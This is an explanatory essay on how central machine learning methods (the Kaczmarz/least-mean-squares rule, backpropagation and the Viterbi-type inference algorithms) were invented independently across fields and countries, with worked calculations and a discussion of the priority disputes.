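# Independent Reinvention of Machine Learning Ideas Across Fields and Countries

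## What counts as an independent reinvention?

Independent reinvention means reaching a result that others have already reached, or are reaching at the same time, without learning of it from them. Sociologists call one form of it multiple discovery and still argue about how common it is. Machine learning, in which a computer program improves at a task by working through examples, offers many well-documented cases. Engineers, physicists, statisticians and economists worked on its central calculations for decades, published them in separate journals under different names, and often discovered the overlap late.

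### The basic vocabulary

In machine learning, a *model* is a calculation that turns an input into an output, such as the pixels of a photograph into the word "cat". Its adjustable numbers are called *parameters*, and training is the search for good values for them. In the simplest model, the parameters are weights. The program multiplies each input number by its weight and adds up the results.

The search needs a score, called the *loss*, which measures how badly the model fits its data. A common choice is the squared difference between the model's output and the right answer, averaged over the examples. *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2020) traces the term to the late 1950s, when pattern recognition researchers borrowed the loss function from statistical decision theory.

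*Gradient descent* is the usual way to reduce the loss. The *gradient* is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The program computes the gradient, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. How far it moves them each time depends on the *step size*.

A *neural network* is a model made of many simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a threshold or a smooth curve, and the outputs of some units become the inputs of others. Today's large language models are neural networks trained with variants of gradient descent.

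### Four fields between 1950 and 1990

Signal processing engineers work with measured signals such as speech, radar echoes and telephone traffic, removing noise, undoing distortion and predicting the next value. From about 1960 they also built adaptive filters, which compute a weighted sum of recent signal values and keep adjusting the weights as new data come in. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) lists uses in antennas, seismic work, high-speed modems and echo cancelling on long-distance telephone lines. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford started with neural networks, moved to adaptive filters when it failed to train networks with several adaptive layers, and returned to neural networks some twenty years later.

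Control theorists study how to make a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, behave as wanted by measuring what it does and correcting it. Often they do not know the system's properties, so they estimate them from its inputs and outputs. They call this system identification, and it is an ordinary case of fitting parameters to data.

Statistical physics explains the bulk behaviour of matter by the interactions of its many particles. Its mathematics entered neural network research in the 1980s through the Hopfield model, a network that settles into stored patterns, and the Boltzmann machine, which adds random fluctuations like those heat produces.

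In the Soviet Union, much of this work was called cybernetics. Kirtchik (2023), in *Soviet scientific programme on AI*, lists machine translation, pattern recognition, statistical learning and economic cybernetics among the new fields grouped under that name from the late 1950s. A CIA report likewise places Soviet research on machine learning and planning "under the general category of cybernetics". Anyone looking for this work therefore needed to search for "cybernetics" rather than "artificial intelligence". Kirtchik also describes an intense circulation of people and ideas between East and West after Stalin's death, so the two sides were not isolated from each other.

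The English-speaking side had its own divisions. According to Mendon-Plasek's *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (2023), artificial intelligence, cybernetics and pattern recognition were already distinct communities by the mid-1950s. They overlapped but agreed on little about which problems mattered.

### Four kinds of repetition

When people say that someone invented an idea twice, they may mean quite different things.

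In a simultaneous discovery, two parties reach a result at about the same time and neither has heard of the other. A near example began in 1937, when Stefan Kaczmarz, a mathematician of the Lwów school in Poland, published a method for solving systems of linear equations by geometric projection. A year later Gianfranco Cimmino published a similar method, which reflects the current guess across all the equations at once and averages the reflections. Sznajder (2015), in *Kaczmarz Algorithm Revisited*, reports that mathematicians took almost no notice of either method.

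A later rediscovery happens after the result is already in print. In 1970, Richard Gordon, Robert Bender and Gabor Herman published a way to reconstruct three-dimensional objects from electron micrographs and X-ray pictures. It was the method Kaczmarz had already published, and two years later it was used in the first medical scanner.

Third, two methods may look different until someone shows that they are equivalent. In 1988 David Andes, of the US Naval Weapons Center, modified a training rule for networks of threshold units by replacing the thresholds with smooth curves. Widrow and his students then recognised that the new rule was mathematically equivalent to backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient in a neural network. Mathematical equivalence does not establish who knew what, or when.

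Finally, an old idea may just get a new name. Widrow's least-mean-squares rule, explained below, is also called the "Widrow-Hoff delta rule", but people who use that name don't claim to have discovered the rule. Researchers can also rediscover an idea and rename it. *Algebraic Methods for Computed Tomography*, a set of course notes from the Technical University of Denmark, states that tomography researchers "rediscovered many methods developed by mathematicians" and call them algebraic reconstruction methods. A reader who knows only the new name will have trouble finding the older work.

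### Two tests

Sorting a case into one of these kinds takes two separate inquiries, one into sameness and one into independence.

Two works can match at three levels. They share a formula if changing the symbols turns one expression into the other. They share an algorithm if the whole procedure matches, including which data it uses, in what order, and how large each step is. Or they may share only a general idea, such as "correct the weights after each mistake", which many methods have in common.

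The perceptron shows why the level matters. Frank Rosenblatt's rule for training this early neural network and the least-mean-squares rule both date from 1959, and Widrow and Lehr state that the two groups developed them independently. The rules share the idea of shifting the weights along the direction of the current input, but their formulas differ. The perceptron rule changes the weights only when the yes-or-no answer is wrong, while least mean squares corrects any remaining numerical error even when the answer is right. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, the perceptron rule will find one; otherwise, it never settles. Least mean squares settles on a reasonable compromise in either case, but may miss a perfect separation when one exists.

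Testing for independence means looking for a way the idea could have reached the later party, such as a paper in a language they could read, a conference, a common teacher, or a letter. The evidence is usually indirect. Authors forget and omit things, so a missing citation proves little. Nor does the existence of an earlier paper prove much about borrowing, since most papers have few readers. Inventors' recollections help, though inventors have a stake in the answer. Conclusions about independence therefore vary in confidence. For the Sauer lemma, a counting result in learning theory, independence is doubtful.

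### A worked example: Kaczmarz and Widrow-Hoff

The solutions of an equation with two unknowns, such as *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5, form a straight line in the plane. Given a list of such equations, Kaczmarz's method starts from any guess and moves it to the nearest point on the first equation's line, then to the nearest point on the next equation's line, cycling through the list repeatedly. With three unknowns the lines become planes, and with more they become hyperplanes. Kaczmarz proved that if a system has as many equations as unknowns and exactly one solution, the guesses converge to that solution from any starting point.

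*Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960), by Widrow and his graduate student Marcian Hoff, describes Adaline, a machine the size of a lunch pail that learned to classify simple shapes. An operator set a pattern on a four-by-four array of switches, each counting as +1 or −1. The machine computed a weighted sum of the sixteen values and one constant input, and a meter showed the difference between that sum and the desired output. The operator then adjusted all seventeen weights by the same amount, up or down. Each adjustment removed one seventeenth of the error, so the error for that pattern ended at zero.

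Both procedures follow one formula. Write *w* for the list of weights, *x* for the input, *d* for the target and *x·w* for the weighted sum:

new *w* = *w* + α · (*d* − *x·w*) · *x* / |*x*|²

Here |*x*|² is the sum of the squared inputs and α is the fraction of the error to remove. Kaczmarz's method uses α = 1, and Adaline's operators did the same, with |*x*|² always equal to 17. Signal processing engineers call the formula the normalised least-mean-squares rule. The plain least-mean-squares rule leaves out the division by |*x*|².

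If the weights start at (0, 0), the input is (1, 2) and the target is 5, then the weighted sum is 0 and the error is 5. The squared length of the input is 1 + 4 = 5, so the correction is 5/5 times (1, 2) and the new weights are (1, 2). They satisfy the equation, since 1 + 2·2 = 5. This is the point on the line closest to the origin, in Kaczmarz's terms, or the setting that removes the error with the smallest change to the weights, in Widrow and Hoff's. The plain rule, which doesn't divide by the squared length, would have moved the weights to (5, 10) with a step size of 1 and given an output of 25.

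With a second equation, the method cycles between the two. Suppose *w*₁ must also equal 3. The next projection moves the guess from (1, 2) to (3, 2), which no longer satisfies the first equation. Projecting onto the first equation again gives (2.6, 1.2). After another full round, the guess is (2.92, 1.04), close to the solution (3, 1).

Anjum (2015), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Signal Processing*, derives Kaczmarz's method and the adaptive filter in one notation and finds that they differ only in that Kaczmarz's method reuses its old equations, while the adaptive filter always takes new data. This distinction is fair for filters but does not always hold for Adaline, which Widrow and Hoff also trained by repeating a fixed set of noise-free patterns. If each correction removes the whole error on the current pattern, this training uses Kaczmarz's algorithm as well as his formula, apart from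 the order of the patterns.

The main difference appears when the data are noisy. Kaczmarz's theorem assumes that all the equations can be satisfied at once, which is seldom true of measurements. Suppose the input (1, 2) comes up repeatedly, and the target alternates between 5 and 6. Full corrections will move the weights back and forth between (1, 2) and (1.2, 2.4) indefinitely. Mishachev and Shmyrin (2019) prove in *On Realization of Limit Polygons in Sequential Projection Method* that, in general, the method ends in a closed cycle of points when the equations contradict one another. Smaller corrections shrink the cycle. With α = 0.1, the output in this example varies only between about 5.47 and 5.53, close to the average of the two readings.

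The main theoretical problem for Widrow and Hoff was how much of each error to correct. By their formula, correcting each error in full leaves the long-run mean squared error 50% above the lowest attainable. Correcting only half of each error reduces that excess to 25%, but learning takes twice as long. Widrow and Lehr later gave 0.1 to 1 as the practical range for α, the fraction of each error corrected.

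The arithmetic is the same, and under some conditions the algorithm is too, but the two sides had different purposes and went on to prove different theorems.

### Reading the present into the past

Historians would warn against calling Kaczmarz a pioneer of machine learning, because that would give him an aim he did not have. He was solving equations, with no training data and nothing to predict. Mendon-Plasek similarly objects to textbooks that treat supervised learning (from examples with the right answers attached) and unsupervised learning (from examples without them) as timeless categories, because historians need to explain how researchers came to sort their work that way. Standards of success have also changed. Before the 1980s, pattern recognition researchers rarely defended a learning program by the percentage of examples it got right, because they knew that differences in data made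 such scores a poor basis for comparison.

Historians disagree about how much present-day interests should shape the study of the past. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, in *The Missing Interdiscipline*, recount a 2014 exchange between two historians of mathematics. Viktor Blåsjö complained that much modern history of mathematics meets high scholarly standards but has little to offer mathematicians or anyone else who isn't a historian. Michael Fried replied that historians should understand the past in its own right, with as little influence from the present as possible. The study of reinvention can draw on both views. Anyone can check today whether two formulas agree, whatever their authors had in mind. But judging whether one author could have learned from the other requires Fried's approach, because it depends on what people at the time read and whom they met.

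### Did Widrow and Hoff know of Kaczmarz?

Widrow and Hoff probably did not know of Kaczmarz's work. Their report cites eighteen references, none of them to Kaczmarz, whose paper had appeared in German in the bulletin of the Polish academy and was not translated into English until 1993. How they reached the rule also suggests that they did not get it from him. Widrow and Lehr recall that the rule existed for several months as a way of reducing errors before anyone noticed that it was a form of gradient descent.

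Widrow and Hoff could have learned of Kaczmarz's method, though. Sznajder notes that it reappeared between 1948 and 1953 in work by Bodewig, Tompkins and Forsythe, and Tompkins and Forsythe published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Widrow and Hoff also mention search methods "devised by numerical analysts", so they knew at least some of the work in that field. They probably reinvented the method independently, but nobody has proved it.

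Researchers in Moscow still called the method by its first inventor's name, Kaczmarz. *An amended Kaczmarz algorithm* (Aved'yan and Tsypkin, 1979) describes it as widely used for identification, which was also one of the main uses of the normalised rule in the West. The two communities were in contact. The 1960 reference list includes a paper that Widrow wrote for that year's international control congress in Moscow. But a Western engineer who searched for "least mean squares" could easily have missed the Soviet work on the same formula.

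## How many times was backpropagation invented?

Between about 1960 and 1987, people in control theory, chemical engineering, numerical analysis, compiler design and neural network research all worked out backpropagation, many of them without knowing of the others. Werbos (2006), in *Backwards Differentiation in AD and Neural Nets*, also calls it "reverse mode" and the "full adjoint method". "Reverse mode" comes from automatic differentiation, the field of writing programs that compute the derivatives of other programs. Control theorists and weather forecasters use the term "adjoint". The number of inventions depends on what exactly counts as backpropagation.

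### One backward pass

Take a small calculation with two inputs:

u = x₁ · x₂

v = u + x₁

y = v²

Running the program forward with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 gives u = 6, v = 8 and y = 64. The program stores these values for the backward pass, which goes through the steps in reverse order and computes how much y changes per unit of change in each quantity. This number is called the quantity's sensitivity, or *adjoint*.

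1. Since y = v², the sensitivity of v is 2v = 16.
2. A change in u passes into v unaltered, so the sensitivity of u is 16 · 1 = 16.
3. The input x₂ affects y only through u, and u changes by x₁ = 2 for each unit of x₂. Its sensitivity is 16 · 2 = 32.
4. The input x₁ affects y along two routes. It enters v directly, which contributes 16 · 1 = 16, and it enters u, which contributes 16 · 3 = 48. Its sensitivity is the sum, 64.

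The gradient is therefore 64 for x₁ and 32 for x₂. As a check, raising x₁ from 2 to 2.001 raises y from 64 to about 64.064. In a neural network, y would be the loss and the weights would be among the inputs.

The obvious alternative is to change each input slightly and run the whole calculation again. With a million weights, that takes a million and one runs for a single training step. Backpropagation needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, and the backward pass takes little computation because each forward operation has one matching backward step of limited size. The product x₁ · x₂ took one multiplication on the way forward and two on the way back, 16 · 2 and 16 · 3, which makes three in all. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) gives the same ratio of three for any calculation made of additions and multiplications, counting only the multiplications.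 For calculations in general, *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) gives a guaranteed ceiling of six times the computation of the forward calculation, and a typical figure of two to three times. These ratios do not depend on the number of inputs.

The order of the calculation also matters. The sensitivity of an input is a sum over every path from that input to the result. If ten layers of ten units lie between one input and one output, with every unit connected to all the units in the next layer, there are ten billion paths but only 920 connections. The backward pass uses each connection once, because it finishes adding up a unit's total effect on the result before it moves on to the units that feed into it.

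The method is efficient only for a calculation with a single result, since each additional result takes more computation. Training meets this condition because the loss is one number. The method also uses a lot of memory, because the program needs the intermediate values in the reverse of the order in which it computed them. Programmers often save only some of these values and recompute the rest, a trade-off known as checkpointing.

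The inventors of backpropagation contributed the single backward pass, which reuses each derivative it computes. Without that pass, neither the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz had in 1676, nor gradient descent on a many-layered model is backpropagation, so several of the priority claims depend on whether someone had it.

### The control theorists' version

Control theorists had the same calculation for quantities that change continuously. Let s be the state of a system, such as a rocket's speed, and c the control, such as its thrust. The state changes at the rate F(s, c), and the engineer wants a good final score f(s) at time T. Cut the time into short steps of length h:

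sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + h · F(sₖ, cₖ)

This is an ordinary chain of operations, so the backward pass applies. Write λₖ for the sensitivity of the final score to the state at step k, and Fₛ for the rate at which F changes with s. The state at step k affects the next state along two routes, directly and through F, just as x₁ did above:

λₖ = λₖ₊₁ + h · Fₛ · λₖ₊₁

Rearranging, dividing by h and letting the steps shrink to nothing gives

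dλ/dt = −Fₛ · λ, with λ(T) = f′(s(T))

This is the *adjoint* or *costate* equation. The value of λ is known only at the end of the flight, so the engineer solves the equation backward in time. (When the state is a list of numbers, Fₛ becomes a table of rates with its rows and columns exchanged.) For example, if the state grows at the rate a · s and the score is the final state, then the final state is the initial state times e^(aT), so the sensitivity to the initial state should be e^(aT). Solving the adjoint equation backward from λ(T) = 1 gives the same result.

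The engineer can also use the sensitivities to improve the control. A small change in the control at step k changes the score at the rate h · F_c · λₖ₊₁, where F_c is the rate at which F changes with c. The engineer therefore needs only one forward run and one backward run to work out how to adjust the control at every step of the flight.

Baydin and colleagues find the essence of the reverse mode in the maximum principle, which Lev Pontryagin's school in Moscow developed in the late 1950s and which gives conditions that the best possible control must satisfy. Henry Kelley, in *Gradient Theory of Optimal Flight Paths* (1960), and Arthur Bryson, in a 1961 paper on allocating resources over several stages, used the sensitivities to improve an imperfect control by gradient steps, which is much closer to training. Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation in 1962 by using only the chain rule,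 where the others had relied on the calculus of variations.

For a network in which every unit connects to all the units in the next layer, the control theorists' procedure from the 1960s is the same algorithm as backpropagation. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, names two refinements missing from the 1960s versions. First, they passed sensitivities from each stage to the one before by multiplying whole tables of derivatives, which wastes computation when most entries are zero. If each of 1,000 units has ten connections to a previous layer of 1,000, only 10,000 of the table's million entries matter. Second, they made no explicit provision for links that skip a stage, like the one from x₁ straight to v in the example, though an engineer could have handled such a link by carrying x₁ along as part of the state. Schmidhuber allows that these refinements may have seemed obvious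 at the time. Their absence affects speed and generality but not the result.

### Chemical plants, rounding errors and political forecasts

Most of the other inventors had no neural network to train.

| Inventor | Date | Problem | Language of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrovskii and colleagues | in use about 1965, published 1971 | models of chemical processes | German |
| Hachtel and colleagues | late 1960s, published 1971 | design of electronic circuits | English |
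| Linnainmaa | 1970 | rounding errors | Finnish, then English in 1976 |
| Werbos | about 1971, thesis 1974 | models of intelligence, then political forecasting | English |
| Speelpenning | 1980 | automatic production of code for derivatives | English |
| Rumelhart | 1982, published 1986 | training networks with hidden layers | English |
| Parker; LeCun | 1985 | training networks with hidden layers | English; French |
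| Griewank | 1987 | a colleague's challenge about the cost of gradients | English |

Griewank dates Ostrovskii's discovery to about five years before Linnainmaa's, but Linnainmaa's thesis appeared a year before Ostrovskii's German paper. The circuit designers, Hachtel and his colleagues, by contrast, discretized the costate equation, so their method looks like a transfer from control theory rather than a reinvention.

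Seppo Linnainmaa was a student at the University of Helsinki when, as he told Griewank, the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He wanted to know how the small rounding errors that a computer makes at each step affect its final result. In the example above, v has a sensitivity of 16, so an error of 0.01 in v changes y by about 0.16. Adding up such products over all the steps gives the total error. Linnainmaa therefore wanted the sensitivities of the intermediate values themselves, which training uses only to calculate the gradients for the weights. He did not present his method as an efficient way to get gradients, and it drew little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Schmidhuber nevertheless regards the 1970 thesis, which includes Fortran code, as apparently the first explicit description of efficient backpropagation for any arrangement of connections.

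In an interview that James Anderson and Edward Rosenfeld published in 2000, Paul Werbos recalled starting from Sigmund Freud's idea that emotional charge flows backward along associations, and turning it into equations. His committee at Harvard did not want a thesis on this. The political scientist Karl Deutsch then offered him a practical problem, a model of nationalism that Deutsch's students had failed to fit to data. Werbos fitted it with his backward method and received his doctorate in 1974. The thesis briefly discusses neural networks, but its title, *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*, does not mention them. In 1975 Werbos lent a copy to Laveen Kanal, a pattern recognition researcher, who later admitted that it had disappeared under his other papers.

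Werbos's independence from the control theorists is uncertain. He had studied decision and control as a minor subject, and Larry Ho, who had written a well-known control textbook with Bryson, sat on his committee, so he certainly had access to the adjoint equation. By Werbos's account, however, Ho doubted that the new method would work, which suggests that neither man recognised it as the one in Ho's textbook. This account relies on Werbos's memory of events some twenty years earlier.

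Bert Speelpenning came to the method from compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. His teacher Bill Gear had asked him to generate efficient derivative code for systems of differential equations. Baydin and colleagues credit him with the first automatic version, which took in an ordinary program and produced the backward pass. Weather forecasters and oceanographers, among the earliest users, wrote the backward pass by hand. They wanted to find the present state of the atmosphere that best fitted past observations, and treated that state as a long list of unknown parameters. Writing the backward version of a large weather model was so laborious that special compilers were eventually developed to do it. Theoretical computer scientists learned the result as the Baur–Strassen method, after a 1983 paper.

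Andreas Griewank's rediscovery is the latest and in some ways the most surprising. In the summer of 1987, soon after he arrived at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, his colleague Jorge Moré challenged him to name a function whose gradient necessarily took much more computation than the function. Griewank found the reverse mode instead. The optimisation specialist Philip Wolfe had already written in 1982 that computing a function and its gradient usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone. The best-known paper on backpropagation in neural networks had already appeared in *Nature* in 1986.

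A cautious count gives five independent inventions of the backward pass, by the control theorists, Linnainmaa, Speelpenning, Rumelhart and Griewank. Linnainmaa, Rumelhart and Griewank each described how the idea came to them, and Speelpenning's starting point was unlike anyone else's. Ostrovskii, David Parker and Yann LeCun probably bring the number to eight. Baydin and colleagues give some support to Parker's case, reporting that Rumelhart's group heard of his work only after making its own discovery. Werbos would be the ninth if he did not get the idea from his training in control.

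In 1967 Shun-ichi Amari proposed training networks with several layers by gradient descent, using one example at a time. He published the work in English in an American engineering journal, so language did not keep Western readers from it. He has a strong claim to gradient training of many-layered networks, but that is distinct from computing the gradients efficiently in a single backward pass. Schmidhuber lists him with those who discussed gradient descent in such systems, not with those who described the efficient method.

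### Why neural network researchers missed it

In the 1960s, neither Widrow nor Rosenblatt could solve the problem of training more than one adaptive layer. Backpropagation would have solved it, but not with the units they used.

A threshold unit outputs 0 below some level of input and 1 above it, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. In the backward pass, the program multiplies each sensitivity by the slope of the unit it passes through, so a threshold unit sends back only zeros. Widrow and Hoff avoided this in Adaline by measuring the error before the threshold. That works for a single layer, but in a deeper network the thresholds of the hidden units still lie between the early weights and the final error.

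Widrow gave this explanation himself when Anderson and Rosenfeld interviewed him. He said that his units all had sharp jumps, but backpropagation needs a smooth curve, and no one at the time knew anything about that. He added that his group "would have given our eye teeth" for such a method.

His memory is good evidence about his own laboratory, but it doesn't hold for the whole field. Rosenblatt's 1962 book includes units with continuous outputs and describes a "back-propagating error correction" procedure, which used rules of thumb rather than derivatives to send error signals to the hidden layer. Smooth units were therefore available, and a belief about the brain seems to have kept people from using them. Werbos recalled proposing smooth units to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in the early 1970s, with recordings from real nerve cells as support. Minsky answered that everybody knew a neuron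 produced only ones and zeros, and that no one would believe two outsiders who contradicted the biologists.

Even researchers who were shown the algorithm could reject it. When David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, explained it to Geoffrey Hinton in 1982, Hinton argued that it would not work. If two hidden units start with the same weights, they compute the same output, receive the same correction and remain identical, so a hundred such units are no more useful than one. Hinton had taken this argument from Rosenblatt's book. Starting from small random weights removes the problem. Hinton also expected training to get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve even though much better settings exist elsewhere. Finally, he tested whether a network that had partly forgotten something would relearn it unusually fast, and he lost interest when it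 did not.

Hinton spent more than a year on Boltzmann machines instead, and found that they were slow and got stuck too. None of his students would program backpropagation, so he wrote it himself over a weekend. His test network had eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and had to turn on the output that matched whichever input was on. He expected the hidden units to settle on the eight three-digit combinations of ones and zeros. The weights looked nothing like that, and he was about to give up again when he checked the error and found that it was zero. The network had solved the problem with intermediate values. Terrence Sejnowski, who had worked with Hinton on the Boltzmann machine, found that backpropagation was about ten times faster.

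These researchers thought poorly of gradient descent, and in the 1960s they could not easily have tested whether they were right. Their concern that it would get stuck in local minima was reasonable in theory. Experiments on faster computers, more than any new argument, showed that local minima were less of a problem than people had feared.

### Schmidhuber, Hinton and Rumelhart

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a prominent neural network researcher, has argued for years that the field credits the wrong people. Synced (2020) reported on his critique of Hinton's Honda Prize, in which he objected that Hinton's best-known papers left out essential earlier work. Hinton replied, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," and named Rumelhart as the inventor.

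Schmidhuber is right about the dates. Linnainmaa's thesis came twelve years before Rumelhart had the idea and sixteen before Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in *Nature*. There is little dispute about who made the method popular, since Schmidhuber himself says that the 1986 paper contributed significantly to this. His remaining complaint is about citation. The famous papers did not mention Linnainmaa, Werbos or the control theorists, and later prize committees may have drawn the wrong conclusion from that.

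Rumelhart conceded to Anderson and Rosenfeld that his group should perhaps have looked harder for precursors, but said they hadn't known there were any. He counted at least three independent discoveries and accepted that Amari might have made another. He defended his group by arguing that others had done little with the method, while his group had seen its uses and tried it on many problems.

Rumelhart's reply is strong for neural networks. He and his colleagues showed that hidden units could learn useful features of their own, and Sejnowski soon trained NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights that learned to read English text aloud. The earlier publications had led to nothing similar. As a general statement, though, the reply is unfair to the precursors, who had used the same calculation to compute flight paths, design circuits and fit political models. Werbos had also seen its use for neural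 networks and published on it in the early 1980s. Rumelhart's reply therefore supports a claim to influence but does not help settle who invented backpropagation first.

### Galushkin's claim

Alexander Galushkin, a Moscow engineer, published *Synthesis of Multilayer Pattern Recognition Systems* in Russian in 1974. His advocates say that the book contains backpropagation and predates Werbos's work.

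The boldest version is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button" of the modern AI revolution*. It gives 28 February 1974 as the day the book went to the printer and August 1974 as the date of Werbos's thesis, and concludes that the six-month gap "rules out independent discovery". But such a short gap makes borrowing less likely, because someone would have had to print the book, get a copy to Massachusetts and read it in Russian, and Werbos would then have had to build a thesis on it, all within six months. Werbos also dated his method to about 1971 and described years of argument with his committee before the thesis was finished. The post acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of a leak, and elsewhere says that the two men worked independently.

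Yasnitsky (2023) makes a better case for early Soviet work in *Необходимость защиты научного приоритета советских и российских ученых при преподавании ИИ-дисциплин* ("The need to protect the scientific priority of Soviet and Russian scientists in teaching AI"). As the title suggests, he too writes as an advocate, but he gives exact references to papers from 1970, 1972 and 1973 by Galushkin and his colleagues Vanyushin, Zak and Tyukhov, which anyone can look up. If the papers contain the method, Galushkin's group was ahead of Werbos's thesis by more than a few months, but not clearly ahead of Linnainmaa and certainly not ahead of Kelley and Bryson.

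The fullest account in English of the work of Galushkin's group is his own later book, *Neural Networks Theory* (Galushkin, 2007). It explains that Soviet researchers preferred "analytical" methods, which computed the gradient from the signals in the network, to "search" methods, which varied the parameters and watched the result. It lists the gradient methods in use before 1974, including one that restarted from random initial weights to deal with local minima. The early studies also replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth arctangent curve. This evidence makes it very likely that the group trained many-layered networks by gradient descent in the early 1970s, using the kind of smooth unit that Widrow's group lacked.

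A correct formula for the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight does not establish that someone used a single backward pass, because each derivative can be evaluated from scratch, which loses all the saved computation. According to the LessWrong post, the 1974 book works from the output error backward through the hidden units, which would be backpropagation in full, but the post reproduces none of the book's equations. A book published in 2007 is also weak evidence of what its author knew in 1974.

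The forewords to the 2007 book don't settle the matter either. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, wrote that Soviet work had been ahead in backpropagation, but he was endorsing the book and compared no texts. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, an American neural network researcher, wrote that Soviet and Western researchers in the field had almost no meaningful contact from before 1960 until about 1990, which supports the view that Western researchers worked independently of Soviet ones. He also noted that Galushkin had access to all the significant Western publications from the 1970s onward, so Galushkin was less isolated from Western work than Western researchers were from his. Galushkin dedicated the book to his teachers in control theory, which means that he, like Werbos, had trained among people who knew the adjoint equation.

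Independent scholarship on the 1974 text is hard to find. Griewank does not mention Galushkin, and neither does Schmidhuber's 2014 account, although it credits forgotten precursors, including Ostrovskii and the Ukrainian Alexey Ivakhnenko. The histories that give Galushkin priority come from his supporters. A translation of the relevant chapters, with their equations, would show whether he reused the sensitivities of later layers to compute those of earlier ones.

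## Why did signal processing, coding, biology and AI arrive at the same inference algorithms?

Backpropagation saves work by finishing one sum before starting the next. A family of methods for *inference*, which here means working out hidden quantities from noisy observations, saves work in the same way. A radio receiver has to recover the transmitted bits from distorted voltages, a speech recogniser has to recover words from a recording, and a navigator has to estimate a ship's position from a few imprecise radar fixes.

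In each of these problems, a hidden quantity depends directly on only a few others. A ship's position depends on where it was a minute ago, and once the navigator knows that, earlier positions don't help predict the current one. When the hidden quantities form a chain like this, and each observation depends only on the hidden quantity at the same step, statisticians call the model a *hidden Markov model*.

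### One small problem, solved twice

Suppose a machine is in state A or state B and is equally likely to start in either. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. A sensor reports the right state with probability 0.8. The sensor reads A, A, B. Either the machine switched at the end or the sensor made a mistake.

Three readings allow eight possible histories, few enough to list, but a hundred allow more than 10³⁰. An algorithm can avoid listing them all by taking the readings in order and keeping only one number for each state.

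To find the most probable history, let that number be the probability of the best history ending in the state, together with the readings so far. After the first reading it is 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1 for B. A machine in A at the second moment either stayed there or came from B, so

best(A) = 0.8 · max(0.4 · 0.9, 0.1 · 0.1) = 0.288

The program discards the worse of the two histories and records which state the better one came from. This is safe because once two histories meet in the same state, whatever follows affects both equally, so the worse one can never overtake the better one.

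To find the probability of each state instead, the program keeps both histories and adds them:

all(A) = 0.8 · (0.4 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1) = 0.296

Nothing else changes.

| Reading | Best history ending in A | Best history ending in B | All histories ending in A | All histories ending in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A | 0.288 | 0.018 | 0.296 | 0.026 |
| B | 0.05184 | 0.02304 | 0.0538 | 0.0424 |

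The best history ends in A, and the program's notes trace it back through A to A. The most probable explanation is therefore that the machine stayed in A throughout and the sensor gave a wrong reading. The last two columns give the probability that the machine is now in A, which is 0.0538 / (0.0538 + 0.0424), or about 56%.

The sums in the table use only the readings up to each moment. To estimate the middle state from all three readings, the program also needs a backward pass. From A, the probability that the next reading is B is 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.26, and from B it is 0.74. Multiplying these by the forward sums gives 0.296 · 0.26 = 0.07696 for A and 0.026 · 0.74 = 0.01924 for B, so the probability that the machine was in A is 80%, down from 92% before the last reading.

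MIT OpenCourseWare's *The sum-product algorithm* explains that both versions work because of the distributive law. Multiplication distributes over addition, so a · b + a · c = a · (b + c), and for non-negative numbers it distributes over the maximum in the same way. The program can therefore factor out a term that many histories share and multiply by it once. With N states and T readings, the work grows as N² · T, while the number of histories grows as Nᵀ.

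The two questions can have conflicting answers. Suppose only three histories are possible: A then A with probability 0.4, B then B with 0.3, and B then C with 0.3. The most probable history is A then A, although the first state is B with probability 0.6. Choosing the most probable state at each moment gives B then A, which cannot happen. Maximising is therefore better for recovering a whole sentence, while summing is better for getting as few wrong bits as possible.

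### The best path in four fields

*Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists seven publications of the maximising algorithm in seven years. The list comes largely from the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, who wrote of a "remarkable history of multiple independent discovery and publication".

| Year | Authors | Field | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Viterbi | information theory | decoding transmitted bits |
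| 1968 | Vintsyuk | speech processing | recognising spoken words |
| 1970 | Needleman and Wunsch | molecular biology | comparing proteins |
| 1971 | Sakoe and Chiba | speech processing | recognising spoken words |
| 1972 | Sankoff | molecular biology | comparing genetic sequences |
| 1973 | Reichert, Cohen and Wong | molecular biology | comparing proteins |
| 1974 | Wagner and Fischer | computer science | comparing strings of text |

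Andrew Viterbi developed his algorithm while looking for a way to teach information theory. He was studying convolutional codes, in which the transmitter sends several bits for each data bit, computed from that bit and the few before it. The recent data bits are the hidden state, and the receiver has to find the most probable sequence of them. Viterbi used the algorithm as a step in a proof about error rates. In the paper, he called it "clearly suboptimal" and impractical as a decoder because it needed too much storage. Forney, in *The Viterbi Algorithm*, quotes him as saying that he was at one point discouraged from publishing the details, until a reviewer, Jim Massey, encouraged him to include them. Only a few specialists read and understood the paper, according to Viterbi (2017), in *The Viterbi Algorithm Demystified*.

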